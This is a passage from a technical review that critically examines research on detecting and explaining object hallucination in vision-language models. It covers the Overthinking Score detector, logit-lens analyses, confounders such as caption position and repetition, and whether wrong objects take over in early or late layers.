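Chance alone probably doesn't explain the match. "Sink" and "soap" are clearly related to washing a dish, and a random draw from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would rarely produce either. But the words in a trace come from the same sentence and picture, not from random draws, so a match is more likely than the formula suggests, even if no word affects another.

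One remedy is to pair each final word with the trace of a different caption that has the same number of distinct tokens. The share of these mismatched pairs that pass the threshold would show how much the token count contributes. Pairing captions of similar scenes, such as two kitchens, would also show how much the setting contributes. Another remedy is to draw the same number of words from every trace before taking the maximum.

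### A common cause

A simpler explanation also fits all of these findings. An unclear image or an open-ended sentence may cause both the many guesses and the error. If a shape could be a bowl, a plate or a hat, no word stands out, so the readings may move from one to another and the final choice is more likely to be wrong. The candidates would be related because they all fit the same scene. "Soap" would then be a by-product of weak evidence, and removing it would not prevent "dish".

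Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that unclear images contribute to hallucination. For objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B had hallucinated, they masked the parts of the image the model had attended to most and had it describe the image again. Sometimes the object disappeared from the description. These cases often involved ambiguous regions, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that had led to "bowl". In other cases the model still mentioned the object and its attention moved elsewhere, as with a microwave in a kitchen that had none. They attribute the first kind to visual uncertainty and the second to expectations from the context. Over 500 images, the first kind was about twice as common.

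This split is approximate because the model wrote a new description each time, and an object could disappear because the new text happened to cover different things. The experiment also didn't count guesses across layers, so it doesn't show whether the hallucinations that vanish under masking have more distinct top-1 tokens than those that persist.

Poor visual information can't explain every case. *NoLan* (2026) examines yes-or-no questions from the random subset of POPE that LLaVA-1.5 had answered with a hallucination. When tested separately, the model's vision encoder could detect with high accuracy whether the object was present. So the information was often available, and the paper assigns a large role to the language prior, what the model would expect to say from the text alone. However, randomly chosen absent objects are the easiest kind, and a caption can involve small or half-hidden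 things that are much harder to recognise.

The position of a word in the caption may be another common cause. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, ranked objects by how late they appeared, using no information about the image or the model's internal state. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this ranking separated hallucinated from real objects with an AUC of 83.4%. They suggest that models may mention large, prominent objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, for later, or that models may infer further objects from those they have already named.

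They then asked models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. Hallucinations moved towards the beginning of the caption, and for LLaVA-1.5-13B, position predicted hallucination much less well. This suggests that an object's difficulty matters more than its position. Late objects may then have more varied traces and more errors because they are harder to identify. The traces in the supplement that follow "In addition" fit this pattern.

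Comparing averages can be misleading in such a situation. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found this for a different internal signal, attention to the image. On average, LLaVA-1.5-7B attends more to the image when it names real objects than when it names hallucinated ones. But among objects at the same position in the caption, it mostly attends to the image as much or more for the hallucinated ones. The average reverses the pattern because attention to the image falls as the caption goes on and hallucinated objects tend to come late, an example of Simpson's paradox.

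The number of distinct tokens could behave in a similar way. Suppose that every object early in a caption goes through 6 words and every late one through 12, whether it is real or not. If 80% of real objects and 20% of hallucinated ones come early, the averages are

real: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2

hallucinated: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.8

Hallucinated objects appear to involve far more guessing, although at any given position there is no difference at all.

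Zohrabi and colleagues identify repetition as a second factor. Captions often mention a real object more than once but usually mention a hallucinated one only once. A second mention of "dog" is probably easy to predict from the text, so its trace may settle early. Including repeated mentions could make real objects look more stable than they were when the model first named them.

Some evidence suggests that position isn't the full explanation. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that final-layer entropy correlated much less with position than most of the internal signals they tested did. When they deleted the sentences before an object, moving it closer to the start, its entropy did not fall the way a proxy for position would have. They didn't test the Overthinking Score or the entropy of intermediate layers, so these could depend more strongly on position.

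Separate evidence suggests that several candidate objects do compete when a model hallucinates. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that attention heads, the parallel units within each attention step, tend to interact with multiple objects in the image when the model produces a hallucinated word. This finding doesn't rely on the logit lens, so it can't be an artefact of reading words from unfinished layers. But a model might attend to several objects because the picture is unclear, in which case the competition is again a consequence of weak visual evidence.

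### Telling the two accounts apart

A first step would be to match each hallucinated object with a real one of the same category, at a similar position, in a similar kind of sentence, with both being first mentions. A hallucinated "couch" after "The room is furnished with a" would be paired with a real "couch" after the same words. If hallucinated objects still have more distinct tokens and more closely related ones, the sentence and the position can't be the reason. Matching the clarity of the image is harder, because an absent object has no size or sharpness to measure.

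Changing the image and the text separately would help with this. Chen, Yang and colleagues gave a model its own caption with a blank grey image and checked whether it still predicted the hallucinated word. Recording the trace during this test would show whether "sink" and "soap" still appear without the picture. One could also keep the image and replace the earlier sentences with neutral text, as they did in another test. If blurring an object raises both the number of guesses and the error rate, that would support a common cause, but it would not rule out confounders, because blurring might cause errors by letting a confounder take effect.

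The decisive comparison would change only the intermediate state and keep the image and caption fixed. In the "dish" example, one would reduce the component of the hidden state that the lens decodes as "soap" at layer 27, then let the remaining layers run. The probability of "dish" should fall if "soap" pulled the model towards it, but stay about the same if both words came from the same weak evidence. Similarity scores cannot distinguish these explanations because they are identical in both cases.

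Tools for experiments of this kind already exist. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another, to find the components involved in hallucination in five vision-language models. Suppressing the components of one pathway reduced object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. This is causal evidence about model components on POPE's yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't show whether a word like "soap" has any effect in a caption.

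An experiment on "soap" would also need controls. The vectors for related words overlap, so weakening "soap" may directly weaken "dish", even if the model never used "soap" to reach "dish". Researchers could weaken a related word that did not appear in the trace, such as "sponge", by the same amount and check whether "dish" weakens as much. They should also repeat the experiment on real objects, where the confounder account predicts that removing a misleading word would do little harm and might even make the correct answer more probable.

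## Predicting hallucination from revision across layers

If a model goes through more guesses before naming a hallucinated object, a program can count the guesses and flag the word, even if the guesses do not cause the error. Shoby and colleagues built such a detector, and most of the figures in their paper describe its performance. Because the detector also uses other signals, good performance supports their account only if the count of guesses improves detection beyond what those signals achieve alone.

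### How the detector works

The researchers drew 4,000 photographs at random from MSCOCO and held out 10% of them for testing. They trained a separate detector for each of three models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, in five steps:

1. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image" and writes a caption of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. GPT-4o labels each object word in the caption as real or hallucinated.
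3. For each object word, the researchers cut the caption just before it and run the model again on the image and the shortened text.
4. During this run, they record the Overthinking Score and, at every layer, the entropy, the attention to the image and the attention to the earlier text.
5. A small classifier learns from the labelled objects to convert these numbers into a probability of hallucination.

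For LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, this gives 97 numbers per object: the Overthinking Score and three measurements at each layer. At each layer, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on. For each image token, the researchers take the largest weight any head gives it, then average these values over all image tokens. They do the same for text tokens.

They tried three kinds of classifier. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of 200 decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The third is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. All three need the vision-language model's internal states, so the method does not work on commercial models that return only text.

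### Results on MSCOCO

Shoby and colleagues compare their detector with three others. MetaToken uses the entropy of the final layer, attention to the image and several other features of the output distribution. HalLoc ignores the decoder layers and passes features from the image encoder to a separate network. SVAR, the Summed Visual Attention Ratio, comes from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* and measures how strongly the model attends to the image in layers 5 to 18:

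SVAR = Σ (1/H) × (V(l,1) + V(l,2) + ... + V(l,H)), summed over l = 5 to 18

H is the number of heads, and V(l,h) is the total weight that head h at layer l gives to the image tokens. On its own, this sum separates real from hallucinated objects with an AUC of about 74% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the same paper, a small network trained on the separate values for each head reached 90.19%. Shoby and colleagues also use a trained version.

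For MetaToken and the overthinking detector, the table shows the gradient-boosting versions.

| Model and measure | SVAR | HalLoc | MetaToken | Overthinking detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, AUC | 85.12 | 80.38 | 88.95 | 89.66 |
| LLaVA-1.5, average precision | 50.68 | 53.61 | 61.03 | 63.04 |
| LLaVA-1.5, F1 | 69.35 | 73.68 | 75.95 | 78.95 |
| Gemma-3, AUC | 74.11 | 79.27 | 77.23 | 85.59 |
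| Gemma-3, average precision | 32.75 | 49.96 | 34.75 | 59.89 |
| Gemma-3, F1 | 47.84 | 67.11 | 67.15 | 74.54 |
| Qwen3-VL, AUC | 75.56 | 83.85 | 84.21 | 86.65 |
| Qwen3-VL, average precision | 35.69 | 59.50 | 38.06 | 61.69 |
| Qwen3-VL, F1 | 50.20 | 74.75 | 74.43 | 74.43 |

On Gemma-3, the overthinking detector clearly beats HalLoc, the next-best method, by 6 points of AUC and 10 of average precision. On LLaVA-1.5, it leads MetaToken by only 0.71 points of AUC, 2 of average precision and 3 of F1. On Qwen3-VL, its F1 is the same as MetaToken's and slightly below HalLoc's. That exact tie is odd because the two methods' average precisions are far apart, at 61.69 and 38.06. The two logistic-regression versions also tie on LLaVA-1.5, at an F1 of 72.88. These ties may be coincidences or copying errors. MetaToken's neural-network version, which the table omits, comes within 0.4 points of the overthinking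 detector's AUC on Qwen3-VL.

The paper gives no error ranges, but we can estimate one. In *Devils in Middle Layers*, LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 2,000 MSCOCO images contained about three usable object words each. At that rate, the 400 test images would provide about 1,250 objects. If 10% to 16% of these are hallucinated, a standard approximation puts the standard error of an AUC near 90% at 1.5 to 2 points. The comparison between two detectors is more precise than that, because detectors tested on the same objects share some of this error, but a lead of 0.71 points could still easily be chance.

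The F1 scores also fluctuate. In Shoby and colleagues' validation runs, which they used to choose the classifiers' settings, the selected neural network scored 78.31 and gradient boosting 74.38. On the LLaVA-1.5 test set, gradient boosting did better, scoring 78.95 to the network's 75.37. The paper does not specify which vision-language model the validation runs used. If it was LLaVA-1.5, changing the sample of images moved F1 by three to five points, about as much as the detector's lead over MetaToken.

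F1 also depends on the cutoff above which a detector flags an object. The paper's F1 appears to be macro-averaged, as HalLoc's results on AMBER imply. If a share h of the objects is hallucinated, a detector that calls every object real then gets

F1 = (1 − h) / (2 − h)

For Gemma-3, where h is about 15%, a detector that never flags anything has an F1 of 46%. SVAR's is barely higher at 47.84, although its AUC of 74.11 shows that it ranks the objects fairly well. A lower cutoff would probably have improved its F1 considerably. AUC and average precision avoid this problem because they do not depend on a single cutoff.

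### Results on AMBER

A detector may learn peculiarities of its training images, so the researchers also applied the detectors trained on MSCOCO to AMBER without retraining them. They did this only for LLaVA-1.5. Their gradient boosting detector reached an AUC of 86.11, an average precision of 36.65 and an F1 of 71.58. The best competing method, again MetaToken with gradient boosting, reached 82.15, 23.48 and 65.54.

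This is better evidence for the detector than its narrow lead on MSCOCO. About 2.3% of the objects are hallucinated, so an uninformative detector would have an average precision of only about 2.3. But even at 36.65, nearly two out of three flagged objects would be real, averaged over all levels of recall, so deleting every flagged object from captions would mostly remove correct ones.

The advantage also depends on the classifier. With logistic regression, the same features gave an AUC of 70.76, well below SVAR and the logistic-regression version of MetaToken, which both scored about 79.5. HalLoc performed at chance level, so beating it on AMBER means little.

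Wang and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 6.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, about three times the rate implied by HalLoc's average precision. The two papers probably count or label objects differently, so it is risky to compare detectors across papers, even those that use the same model and images.

### What the score adds

The Overthinking Score is only one of the detector's 97 inputs, so the detector's overall performance does not show how useful the score is. In the main paper, Shoby and colleagues report that adding the score raises AUC from 86.58 to 89.73. The neural network scores 89.73 on LLaVA-1.5, so 86.58 is presumably the same network's result without the score.

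The score is the share of distinct top-1 tokens multiplied by the average entropy. The classifier already has the entropy of every layer, so the only new information in the score is the number of distinct tokens. The gain of about three points from adding the score is the paper's most direct estimate of what counting guesses contributes, though multiplying the two quantities may also make the pattern easier to learn. Without the score, the classifier would have fallen behind the best version of MetaToken.

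In the supplement, Shoby and colleagues report a second comparison, with gradient boosting. To compare the other inputs fairly with the score, they averaged each one over the layers, which left four numbers per object.

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| All four | 83.33 |
| Without entropy | 82.91 |
| Without image attention | 82.42 |
| Without text attention | 80.49 |
| Without the Overthinking Score | 79.93 |

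Removing the score lowers performance more than removing any other feature, though removing text attention lowers it almost as much. Using separate values for each layer instead of averages makes a larger difference, bringing gradient boosting to 89.66. Knowing at which layers the model is uncertain or attends to the image thus seems to add about six points, roughly twice as much as the score adds.

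The researchers also added the score to the existing detectors on LLaVA-1.5.

| Detector | AUC before | AUC after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 85.12 | 86.67 | 69.35 | 75.06 |
| HalLoc | 80.38 | 88.53 | 73.68 | 72.97 |
| MetaToken, logistic regression | 85.41 | 87.67 | 72.88 | 70.09 |
| MetaToken, gradient boosting | 88.95 | 89.15 | 75.95 | 76.14 |
| MetaToken, neural network | 86.81 | 89.23 | 73.89 | 72.35 |

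Every AUC rises, but F1 falls for three of the five methods, and the strongest detector gains only 0.2 points on either measure. These results don't support the paper's claim that every method improves substantially. The falls in F1 may reflect a poor cutoff, because a better ranking should allow a better F1 at some cutoff. HalLoc gains the most, eight points of AUC. It has no access to the decoder layers, so almost any informative signal from them might help it. Adding a different number instead of the Overthinking Score, such as the entropy of one layer or the word's position in the caption, would show how much of the gain is specific to the score.

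The supplement also reports SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs by how much each one changed it. They averaged 0.007 for the score, 0.004 for each kind of attention and 0.002 for entropy. But the score is calculated partly from entropy, and when inputs overlap, SHAP can attribute to one input some influence that it would attribute to another if the first were left out. SHAP values describe what the classifier relies on, so they cannot show that revision causes hallucination.

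The paper doesn't report an AUC for the score, the number of distinct tokens or the average entropy, each on its own. It does plot the score for real and hallucinated objects, and the two distributions overlap less than they do for three other indicators. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates a baseball bat with a final-layer entropy of only 0.299 and an Overthinking Score of 2.676. Such low entropy indicates a confident prediction, so a detector that used only final-layer entropy would probably miss the error, but it is unclear how often the score catches such cases.

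### The first five layers

If changing guesses about the object were the main signal, a detector would need the layers where they appear. Shoby and colleagues trained their neural network on different groups of LLaVA-1.5's layers, which are numbered 0 to 31.

| Layers | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 85.14 | 67.67 |
| 5–18 | 87.37 | 71.61 |
| 19–31 | 88.93 | 74.75 |
| 31 only | 83.79 | 68.76 |
| All | 89.73 | 75.37 |

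They conclude that all layers are useful and that the later ones perform best. But the first five layers reach 85.14, more than the last layer alone and about the same as SVAR. This is 35 points above chance, compared with nearly 40 for the full detector. The logit lens is least reliable in these layers, so the model is unlikely to have already formed and discarded several object guesses there.

The paper does not specify how the researchers handled the Overthinking Score in this test. If they computed it over all layers and added it to every group, the result for layers 0 to 4 would include information from later layers. *Devils in Middle Layers* does not have this problem, because its detector used only attention to the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the detector's AUC was 89.57 with layers 0 to 4 and 90.28 with all layers. So the first five layers contain most of the usable attention signal,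 although no one has counted guesses that early.

Those layers could indicate how far the caption has progressed. Shoby and colleagues average text attention over all earlier text tokens. Each head distributes a total weight of 1, so the average tends to fall as the text grows. With 32 heads, it cannot exceed 32/n for n text tokens, which is 0.64 for 50 tokens and 0.16 for 200. Real values will be much lower but should follow the same trend. The text-attention inputs therefore give the classifier a rough measure of the word's position, and hallucinated objects tend to come late in the caption.

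Attention to the image also changes with position. Zohrabi and colleagues found that, at first mentions of objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image in the first ten layers declines rapidly as the caption goes on. At a given position, it hardly differed between real and hallucinated objects. This suggests that much of what a detector learns from the early layers is about position in the caption rather than the object. However, they averaged over heads, which may hide differences in individual heads that a trained classifier could use.

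### The case against attention

Shoby and colleagues argue that the amount of attention to the image is a poor sign of hallucination when the scene strongly suggests certain objects. A model may attend strongly to part of a kitchen picture and then name a microwave that isn't there, because kitchens often have them. A detector that associates strong attention with real objects would miss this error.

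To test this, they used a language model to match each caption to the closest of 21 scene labels, such as "kitchen" or "beach". They counted an object as strongly expected if its name and the label had a similarity in meaning above 0.6. On these objects, they report an AUC of 76.92 and an F1 of 48.86 for SVAR, compared with 86.36 and 82.59 for their own detector.

The 34-point gap in F1 exaggerates the difference. A detector that labeled every object real would also get an F1 of 48.86 if about 4.5% of the selected objects were hallucinated. The paper does not give the actual share, but SVAR may have flagged very few objects at the chosen cutoff. Its AUC shows that it still ranked objects much better than chance. The 9-point gap in AUC is the fairer comparison, and it supports the claim that SVAR has more trouble in such scenes.

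The selection is also questionable because similarity in meaning differs from how often two things occur together. A microwave might be common in kitchens but fall below the 0.6 threshold. The researchers do not report how many objects passed the filter, and they did not include MetaToken or HalLoc in this comparison.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that real and hallucinated objects received about the same average attention to the image in layers 20 to 27. *Devils in Middle Layers* had reported more attention for real objects, but in layers 5 to 18, so both findings can be correct. Both are also consistent with Zohrabi and colleagues' finding that the difference in those earlier layers mostly disappears or reverses among objects at the same position.

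Which heads attend to the image, and at which layers, appears to be very informative for predicting hallucination, though the total amount of attention may be misleading. When Zohrabi and colleagues replaced all attention inputs to their detector, HaloProbe, with random noise, its AUC on LLaVA-1.5 dropped from 93.5 to 82.8. Replacing the final layer's confidence signals with noise lowered it only to 92.9. HaloProbe receives separate attention values for each head and layer, so it can use differences that cancel out in an average.

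### Using the lens without counting guesses

Some detectors apply the logit lens to a single stage of the computation and ignore how the guesses change. Wang and colleagues, for example, check whether the image regions the model attends to support each object word it writes. They decode the three image tokens with the most attention and flag the object if none of the decoded words is close to it in meaning.

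On 500 MSCOCO images, they report an F1 of 0.793 (their precision of 0.787 and recall of 0.796 give 0.791), compared with 0.684 for SVAR. The similarity to the overthinking detector's F1 of 78.95 on the same model is a coincidence, because the two scores are calculated differently. Wang and colleagues compute F1 for a single class and take their labels from CHAIR, while Shoby and colleagues appear to average over two classes and use GPT-4o for labels.

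In *Instruction Lens Score*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the lens to the instruction, "Please describe the image in detail." In these models, the instruction comes after the image, so its hidden states can contain information about the image. They decode these states at the second-to-last layer and, for each object word the model writes, such as "dish", take that word's highest probability across the instruction positions. The full score, which requires no training, also uses the similarity between the object's hidden state and those of the image and the instruction.

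On MSCOCO, Lai and colleagues report an AUC of 86.93 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 81.02 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In the same tests, the untrained version of SVAR scored 73.97 and 75.36, and output entropy scored 63.29 and 66.23. The highest probability among the instruction positions alone scored 80.41 and 77.06.

This signal comes from the hidden states of the instruction, which are final before the model writes the first word of the caption because a token can only draw on earlier positions. They therefore cannot depend on the guesses the model goes through later, when it computes "dish", so a hallucination is partly predictable before any revision of that word begins. Part of the effect may come from the words themselves, since common objects such as people may have high probabilities in general and also tend to be in the image when the model mentions them. But the result fits the idea that weak visual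 evidence causes both the changing guesses and the error. It does not rule out that revision makes the error more likely.

Lai and colleagues also show that detection becomes harder as models improve. They tested a version of LLaVA trained further on AI feedback, which hallucinated 6.7% of its objects, compared with 22.3% for LLaVA-1.5. Their score's AUC fell to 80.14, and that of GLSIM, the strongest competing method on the original model, fell from 83.24 to 72.36. They suggest that the further training removed the easy cases. The overthinking detector may face the same difficulty, since its AUC is a few points lower on the newer Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL than on LLaVA-1.5.

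The overthinking detector also adds more time than Lai and colleagues' score. In Shoby and colleagues' timings, generating a caption took 4.21 seconds, and generating it with hallucination detection took 5.61 to 5.77 seconds, about 36% longer. HalLoc took 5.03 seconds and SVAR 8.07. Lai and colleagues' score added about 0.1 seconds to the 1.87 seconds taken to generate the answer, or about 6%. This comparison is rough because the hardware and implementations differ. The overthinking detector also needs thousands of labelled objects for each model.

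Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues include the Overthinking Score among the detectors they test, so their papers provide no independent check of its results.

### Position and repetition

A detector can reach an AUC of 81.7 on LLaVA-1.5 without any information about the image or the model's internal state. Zohrabi and colleagues showed this by replacing all of HaloProbe's internal inputs with noise, which left only the word's position, the number of times the caption mentions the object, and whether this is the first mention. Adding the final layer's confidence signals raised the AUC by only about one point.

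An AUC of 85 or 90 is less impressive against this baseline of 81.7 than against the 50 of a random guess. Shoby and colleagues averaged four inputs and reached 83.33 on the same model, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the images and labels differ. They do not report a baseline of this kind, so it is unclear how much better their detector is than one that uses only the caption.

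POPE partly tests whether SVAR depends on position, because its answers always come directly after a short question, so position can't help predict hallucination. In Lai and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, SVAR's AUC fell from 73.97 on captions to 51.62 on POPE, which is close to chance. We would expect this drop if SVAR had depended on position, but it could instead be because POPE's answers are "yes" or "no" rather than object words. With another model, mPLUG-Owl3, SVAR still reached 67.16 on POPE.

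HaloProbe separates the two kinds of evidence. One network estimates g, the probability that an object is real given its position and the number of mentions. A second network, which also sees the internal signals, trains on data where real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and number of mentions. It cannot gain anything by relying on those features alone. If its estimate is f, the combined probability that the object is real is

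p = f·g / (f·g + (1 − f)·(1 − g))

Suppose the internal signals suggest a hallucination (f = 0.3), but the object comes early in the caption, where most objects are real (g = 0.9). Then p is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The object still counts as probably real, but comparing f and g shows that this is due to its position.

To see how much a conventional detector relies on such shortcuts, Zohrabi and colleagues tested one only on unusual cases, namely hallucinated objects near the start of a caption and real objects near the end. Its average accuracy over the two groups was 52.7%, barely above chance. HaloProbe reached 62.3%, and both figures are far below its 90% accuracy on ordinary data.

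However, position does not fully explain the second network's performance. Balancing the test data by position lowered its AUC from about 92 to 87.7, which is still far above chance, so the model's internal signals do contain information about whether an object is real. These signals were mostly attention values, though, and the experiment did not measure revision.

The Overthinking Score could partly reflect position and repetition, because objects mentioned late in a caption may produce more guesses and repeated mentions fewer. Shoby and colleagues seem to include repeated mentions, since their examples mark "cars" and then "car" in one caption.

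Adding the score improved AUC by about three points, even though the classifier's text-attention inputs already roughly indicate position. If the score only measured position, it should have added less. But those inputs measure position imperfectly and may contain little information about repetition, so part of the improvement could still come from the caption.

A direct test would take little work, because the researchers already have the captions and labels. They could add position, number of mentions and first mention to the inputs and check whether the score still improves the result. If the score still added about three points, the variety of guesses would seem to contain information about the object itself.

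## At which depth the wrong object takes over

A detector can flag a hallucinated word without showing where in the network the error arose. Two competing accounts place the error at different depths. In the first, the middle layers favour an object that is in the image, and the last layers replace it with one that isn't. Kaya and colleagues called this late reversal "destructive overthinking" in image classifiers. In the second, the wrong object becomes the top guess in an early layer and remains so through the later layers. Neither account requires a long series of different guesses, so both compete with Shoby and colleagues' explanation.

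### Right words that lose in the last layers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *MLLM Can See?* that the switch from the right object to the wrong one happens in late layers. They first used probes, small classifiers that predict a known fact from a hidden state. They gave LLaVA-1.5 an image and the sentence "The image contains", completed with the name of an object. For each of the 32 layers, they trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the sentence to predict whether the object was in the image. The training data were 1,200 balanced pairs of present and absent objects from MSCOCO.

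They then tested the probes on objects that LLaVA-1.5 had named in its own descriptions of AMBER images. The best probe was correct for about 80% of the objects that did not exist, so in those cases the hidden state contained enough information to expose the mistake. Accuracy was higher in earlier layers and declined towards the final layers.

But the sentence already names the object, so the probe only has to check one word against the picture, which is easier than choosing what to name. The probe was also trained on correct labels, and the later layers may not use the information it found.

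A second experiment used the logit lens. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO images, cut each caption just before a hallucinated object and ran the model again, much as Shoby and colleagues did later. As candidates for the next word, they took the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the final layer's probability. They kept only the cases where at least one candidate was true of the image, then looked for layers l where

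p(l, true candidate) − p(l, hallucinated token) ≥ threshold

Such layers lay mainly between 20 and 28. In one example, the correct words "umbrella" and "blue" have high probabilities from layer 18 onwards. The wrong words "bird" and "green" become probable only around layer 30, when the probabilities of the correct words drop sharply below theirs.

To see how often the middle layers point to a true word, the researchers picked the candidate with the highest probability anywhere in layers 20 to 28. It was true in 61.69% of cases, and in 71.14% when they also included layers 15 to 19. They give no chance level. If two of three candidates are true, a random pick is right 67% of the time, so these rates could be impressive or unremarkable depending on the share of true candidates in the lists.

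The researchers suspected that the language prior suppresses the true words, so they removed the image and kept the text. The hallucinated token was still among the candidates in 91.05% of cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the candidate list covers 90% of the probability and can be long. The paper also has no matching figure for real objects, which may be just as easy to guess from the text. The model generated that text while it had the image, so the text already describes the scene. The test used the final output, so it can't show that the prior takes effect in the last layers rather than earlier.

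Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *DAMO*, found a similar pattern in another model, MiniGPT-4. They asked it about colours, numbers and directions in MSCOCO photographs, collected 100 hallucinated answers and tracked the key word's probability across the layers. In 75 of the 100, the model seemed to extract the right information before the error emerged in the later layers. In their example, a picture shows two people skiing. "Two" becomes the most probable word, but another word overtakes it by the last layer.

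Such questions have one right answer, so a reversal is easier to recognise than in a caption. But they are about the properties of things in the picture, and none tests whether the model names an absent object. The paper also gives no numerical rule for deciding which answers showed the pattern.

### The cases these studies leave out

Comparing a middle layer with the final one gives four possible outcomes.

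| | Final word right | Final word wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right word leads in the middle | Stable success | Late reversal |
| Wrong word leads in the middle | Late correction | Persistent error |

Both lens studies examine only wrong final answers (the right-hand column), so neither shows how often a late change corrects a wrong guess. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and 75 of the wrong ones are late reversals, where the middle layers had the right object and the last layers changed it. If the last layers also corrected 200 wrong guesses, they raised accuracy from 77.5% to 90%. If they corrected only 10, they lowered it from 96.5% to 90%. The share of wrong answers that are late reversals is 75% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the last layers improve accuracy overall.

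The filter that Wang, Chen and colleagues applied also removes the most confident errors and keeps those where a true word was still a candidate at the final layer. If the hallucinated token has more than 90% of the final probability, it is the only candidate, so the case is dropped. The filter would probably have removed one of Shoby and colleagues' examples, a hallucinated baseball bat with a final-layer entropy of 0.299, because entropy that low means the leading token has a probability of at least 91%. Persistent errors may well be more common among the removed cases.

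The paper doesn't report how many cases passed. If half of all hallucinations passed, and the 61.69% applies to those, a true word was the strongest candidate in layers 20 to 28 for only about 31% of all hallucinations.

Another difficulty is that several words can be right at the same point in a caption. After "Additionally, there is a", a street scene might allow "bench", "tree" or "person". If "person" leads at layer 24 and the model then writes "car" when there is no car, it didn't necessarily rule out a car and then change its answer. The last layers may have lowered the score for "person" because the caption had already mentioned one, leaving "car" as the next most plausible word. The late change would still cause an error, but it would be hard to separate its useful part (avoiding repetition) from its harmful part.

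### Errors that form early

The most explicit evidence for early commitment comes from a study of an audio model. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-Omni, a 48-layer model that can answer multiple-choice questions about audio clips. They gave it each clip once as sound and once as a caption the model had written itself. For a clip of a roar, it answered "lion" from the sound but "wolf" from the caption.

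In 73 cases the model answered correctly from the sound and wrongly from the caption. They used the logit lens on these cases to find the depth at which the wrong concept first took over in the caption run. The median was 12% of the way through the network, or about layer 6. The wrong concept had taken over by 20% depth in 58.9% of cases, and before the output layer in 84.9%. The sound also first detectably changed the reading of the right answer at about 12% depth. They conclude that the model typically settles on a plausible but wrong concept at about this depth and "never revises it".

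The study's design makes this result more likely. The model made its errors while reading a caption that had lost the decisive detail, instead of listening, so it had little chance to find the right answer first and then drop it. A vision-language model still has the image when it hallucinates, so it could find the right object and then drop it.

The depth itself is also doubtful. Fan and colleagues warn that the logit lens is noisy in early layers and limit their main claims to depths between 35% and 80%, but the median onset of 12% is far below that range. In the first 35% of the network, the lens's top option was correct 41.0% of the time with the real sound and 38.0% with silence, a difference that chance could easily explain. An option can therefore rank high in these layers for reasons unrelated to the clip. Showing that an early "wolf" is a commitment would require knowing how often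 the top option in early layers is overtaken later, including in runs that end with the right answer.

The other experiment changes the hidden states directly. It uses ten clips that the model answered correctly with sound but wrongly with the sound blanked, and copies states at the audio positions from the run with sound into the run without it. Copying states in the first 35% of the layers restored all ten correct answers, and copying them in the middle layers restored nine. Copying them in only the last fifth restored none, because by that depth the model had already passed the information it needed from the audio positions to later positions in the sequence.

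This doesn't establish when the answer itself became the top guess, because the model produces the answer at a different position. In a clip about the assassination of President Kennedy, the lens showed "assassination" at an audio position throughout the middle layers. The answer, "Dallas", ranked first at the answer position only in the last layers.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test on images in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They put 9,000 POPE questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained two probes at each layer on the hidden state at the end of the question. The first predicted whether the object was in the image and reached an AUC of 0.958 at layer 8. The second used only questions about absent objects. It predicted whether the model would wrongly answer "yes" and reached an AUC of 0.970 at layer 12.

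They infer that the answer is settled in the middle of the network, but a probe can predict an error before the model has made it. At layer 12, the hidden state may show that the question is about a common object in a suitable scene, such as a chair in a dining room, where this model tends to answer "yes". A probe could predict the mistake from that alone, even if the model still gave "yes" and "no" similar scores.

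The AUC may also be somewhat too high. The questions cover 500 images, with 18 questions per image. If the researchers split the questions at random into training and test sets, the same images would appear in both. The model hallucinated on only 5.7% of the questions about absent objects, or about 257 cases, which is a small sample for a classifier with thousands of input features.

The two probes don't favour either account. By layer 12, the presence probe can detect that an object is absent, as late reversal requires, and the other probe can predict that the model will claim it is present, as early commitment requires. But the presence probe did worse on questions that the model answered "yes", where it separated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUC of about 0.89, compared with 0.958 for all questions. Some of the model's errors therefore seem to involve pictures that are also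 hard for the probe, which fits weak visual evidence better than a clear recognition that later layers override.

A simpler way to test whether a model can recognise its mistake is to ask it. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, took objects from captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B and asked the model that wrote each caption about its objects one at a time, showing it the image without the caption. The models denied that 44% to 62% of their hallucinated objects were in the image and confirmed the rest.

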